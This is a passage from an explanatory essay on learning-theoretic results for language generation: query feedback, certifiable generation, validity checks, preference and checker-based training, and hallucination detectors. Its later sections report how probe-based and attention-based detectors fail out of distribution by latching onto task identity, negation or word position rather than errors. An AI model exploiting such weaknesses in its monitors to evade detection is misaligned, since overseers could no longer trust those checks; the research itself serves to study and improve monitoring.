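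Endless questions help with some collections too large to list. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that there must be a numbered list of infinite sets such that every candidate contains at least one of them. The generator takes the first set on the list and asks, one by one, whether its members are in K. When an answer is "no", it moves to the next set. It eventually reaches a set inside K and stays there, so its output stops changing, and it needs no examples. If every infinite set is a candidate, no such list exists, because for any list we can build an infinite K that lacks a member of each set on it.

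Even this generator has no way to detect that it has reached a safe set. Mansouri and colleagues therefore define certifiable generation, in which the generator must eventually declare its output valid, and may do so only if the output lies in every candidate that fits the evidence. When the generator can ask questions, certifiable generation is possible exactly when each candidate has a finite set of truths and a finite set of falsehoods such that all candidates containing those truths and none of those falsehoods share infinitely many statements.

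Suppose the lamp was off on exactly one day. A generator that receives only examples can be right about an unseen day, but the examples can never confirm it. If the generator can query the days in order, it eventually receives the answer "no", and that single labelled falsehood determines K.

For other collections, a learner can't become certain no matter how many questions it asks. Suppose the domain includes "the lamp was off on day n" for every n, and the lamp was off on at most one day. A learner can easily identify K by guessing that the lamp was always lit and changing its guess only if an example reports an off day. But if the lamp was lit every day, then after any finite number of examples and answers, as far as the learner can tell, the lamp could still have been off on any day not yet mentioned. Mansouri and colleagues prove that some collections are identifiable in the limit although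 no generator can certify its output, even if it can ask questions.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) reports a related contrast found by Steffen Lange and Sandra Zilles. A learner that proposes whole sets and receives counterexamples can learn the same collections as Gold's learner with an informant. A learner that asks only about single statements and must then stop can learn only the collections that a learner with labelled data could identify in one final guess.

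When certainty is possible, the amount of evidence needed depends on who chooses it. For finite collections, Mansouri and colleagues prove that at most one well-chosen true example is needed to certify an infinite set of outputs. In the earlier example with an alphabet of ten letters, an adversary could present more than three million strings before showing one that distinguished the two languages. A teacher could begin with a string that contains the second letter twice, which only one of the languages allows. Infinite collections can require more examples. Suppose that either two lamps were both lit every day, or one was lit every day and the other on at most two days. A teacher then needs to give three examples of days when the same lamp was lit, because two could be the only days it was lit.

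Well-chosen questions can also replace very many examples. Butoi and Cotterell extend the bound for regular languages to a generator allowed f questions. If two remaining candidates disagree on a statement, asking about it eliminates at least one of them, so f such questions leave at most c − f of the c candidates. For four machines with ten states each and a two-letter alphabet, the bound falls from 2^10,000 examples to 2^1,000 after one question and 2^100 after two.

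### Checking a model's own outputs

In all these models, K is one of the candidates. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption and considers which generative model to choose when none of the available ones matches the data. Its example is a corpus of articles from a leading mathematics journal and poems by four-year-olds. A model may learn the style of the articles without learning to write valid proofs, and the corpus contains no evidence that the model's proofs are invalid.

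The learner receives true examples and can ask an oracle whether an output is clearly invalid. For formulas written in the typesetting language LaTeX, the oracle could be a compiler. The learner must produce almost no invalid outputs while covering the examples almost as well as the best available model that never produces any.

The number of questions a learner needs depends on whether it must choose one of the available models. Suppose each model outputs "0" half the time and one other statement otherwise. The data contain only "0", and just one of the other statements is valid. A learner restricted to these models must search for that statement, which takes more questions as the domain grows. Without the restriction, it can always output "0". Hanneke and colleagues prove that the restricted task can require exponentially many questions even for simple families of models, while the unrestricted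 task needs only polynomially many.

Their method works in rounds. The learner rules out every model that can produce an output on its list of known invalid outputs, then picks the remaining model that best fits the examples. It generates a batch of outputs from this model and asks the oracle whether each is valid. If all are valid, it returns the model. Otherwise it adds the invalid outputs to its list and starts another round.

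If no model passes within R rounds, the learner picks one of the R models at random and filters its outputs. It keeps an output only if a model from a later round could also have produced it, and otherwise substitutes an output known to be valid. This removes most invalid outputs because a later model that shared many of them could probably have produced one already on the list, and the learner would have excluded that model. On average over the rounds, the filter removes at most a share 1/R of the true distribution, because a true statement is lost only if the learner picks the last model that could produce it.

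The bound on the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of available models, so squaring the number of models only doubles the bound. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) reports that a limited number of questions is often enough when the set of valid outputs belongs to a class of finite VC dimension.

These questions are efficient because they concern what the model produces. The same idea gives a simple audit, which is to check a random sample of the model's outputs. If the model's error rate is above 5%, the chance that 59 random outputs are all correct is less than 5%. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 random outputs, all correct. This audit achieves far less than detection in the limit. It bounds how often the model errs on the kind of questions in the sample, but it doesn't show which of the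 remaining outputs are false, and it must be repeated when the model or the questions change.

### Feedback in training

Karbasi and colleagues present their result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining can reduce hallucinations while limiting the loss of breadth. The general point is sound, because negative examples remove an obstacle that no number of positive examples can. But both theorems assume that the labels are complete and correct. Developers have labels for only a small number of claims, mostly ones their own models produced, and those labels show what raters or checking programs accept, which may be false.

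Preference training, a common method, doesn't even label statements as true or false. Raters compare two answers, x and y, to the same question, and the usual model gives each answer a score r such that

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Because only differences between scores matter, adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The comparisons alone therefore contain no threshold that separates true answers from false ones. Even when both answers are false, one is ranked above the other. A rater who prefers a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know" supplies a misleading example.

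Reinforcement learning against a checker comes closer to Jain and Kinber's counterexamples. The model attempts a problem, and a program tests the answer, for instance by running code or verifying a proof. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each possible answer and turns these scores into probabilities pₐ in the standard way. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the expected reward J is the probability of a correct answer. A small change in the score of answer a then changes J at the rate

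pₐ · (rₐ − J),

where rₐ is the reward for that answer. If J is 0.6, this rate is −0.18 for a wrong answer that the model gives 30% of the time, and −0.0006 for one that it gives 0.1% of the time. Training thus pushes hardest against the mistakes that the model makes often, and does almost nothing about falsehoods that it rarely produces on the training problems. If a different kind of question makes those falsehoods likely, the earlier feedback may not have touched them.

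The checker also has to be right. This is a reasonable assumption for proofs in a formal language, where the labels on the proofs a model submits are close to those an informant would give. For claims about history or medicine, the checker is usually a person or another model, and may share the errors of the model being checked.

### Detectors on new kinds of data

Researchers can also use labels to train a separate detector. Many such detectors are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a detector called SAPLMA on sentences labelled true or false. It outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities, and Karbasi and colleagues cite this result as evidence that negative examples are valuable. Such a detector has to generalise from labelled claims to unlabelled ones, which is the step the detection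 theorem does not cover.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They fitted detectors to RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses in which human annotators marked claims that the supplied material didn't support. They then applied the detectors to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated response higher than a random sound one, so guessing yields 0.5. The table gives their results for the language model LLaMA-2 7B.

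| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on internal states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on sparse features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on internal states | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Even the results on RAGTruth were less impressive than they looked. The dataset mixes three tasks, and LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into prose, but in only about half when answering questions or writing summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the response and labels it hallucinated whenever the task is data-to-prose. This rule reached an AUC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 of ReDeEP, previously the leading method. On the data-to-prose task alone, ReDeEP scored 0.40, worse than guessing. A simple probe could identify the task perfectly from the model's internal states,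 so a detector that reads those states can easily end up detecting the task instead of the error.

The rules "this response is hallucinated" and "this response comes from the data-to-prose task" agree on many of the labelled examples, so more labels of the same kind would not separate them well. Separating them takes labelled examples on which they disagree, just as Gold's learner needs a statement on which two candidates differ. Negating sentences is a good way to get such examples, because it reverses their truth and changes little else. Dubanowska and colleagues report earlier work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. The probe may have learned something like "true and contains no negation".

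These experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024 and tested only one kind of falsehood, errors relative to a supplied text. But newer work on models that describe images found a similar shortcut. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for detecting objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. Each method computes a score from signals such as the model's confidence or its attention to the image, without learning from labels.

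Models tend to invent objects late in a caption, so Chen and colleagues tried a detector that uses only a word's position. Its average AUC over six models was 0.797, against 0.813 for the best of the seven methods. To test whether the methods also relied on position, they either deleted the sentences before an object, which moved the object earlier in the caption, or replaced them with uninformative text, which left it roughly where it was. For the two methods based on attention, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall in their scores. In a setting where position was no longer a good guide to which objects were invented, methods that depended on it fell almost to chance.

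A lack of labelled falsehoods is therefore not the only cause of the failures. A detector can appear to work on a benchmark because the hallucinations there correlate with something easier to recognise. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on such features and testing it on a dataset that wasn't used to train or tune it. They also suggest replacing the search for a general detector with narrower questions, such as whether the model has information about the person or thing it is writing about.
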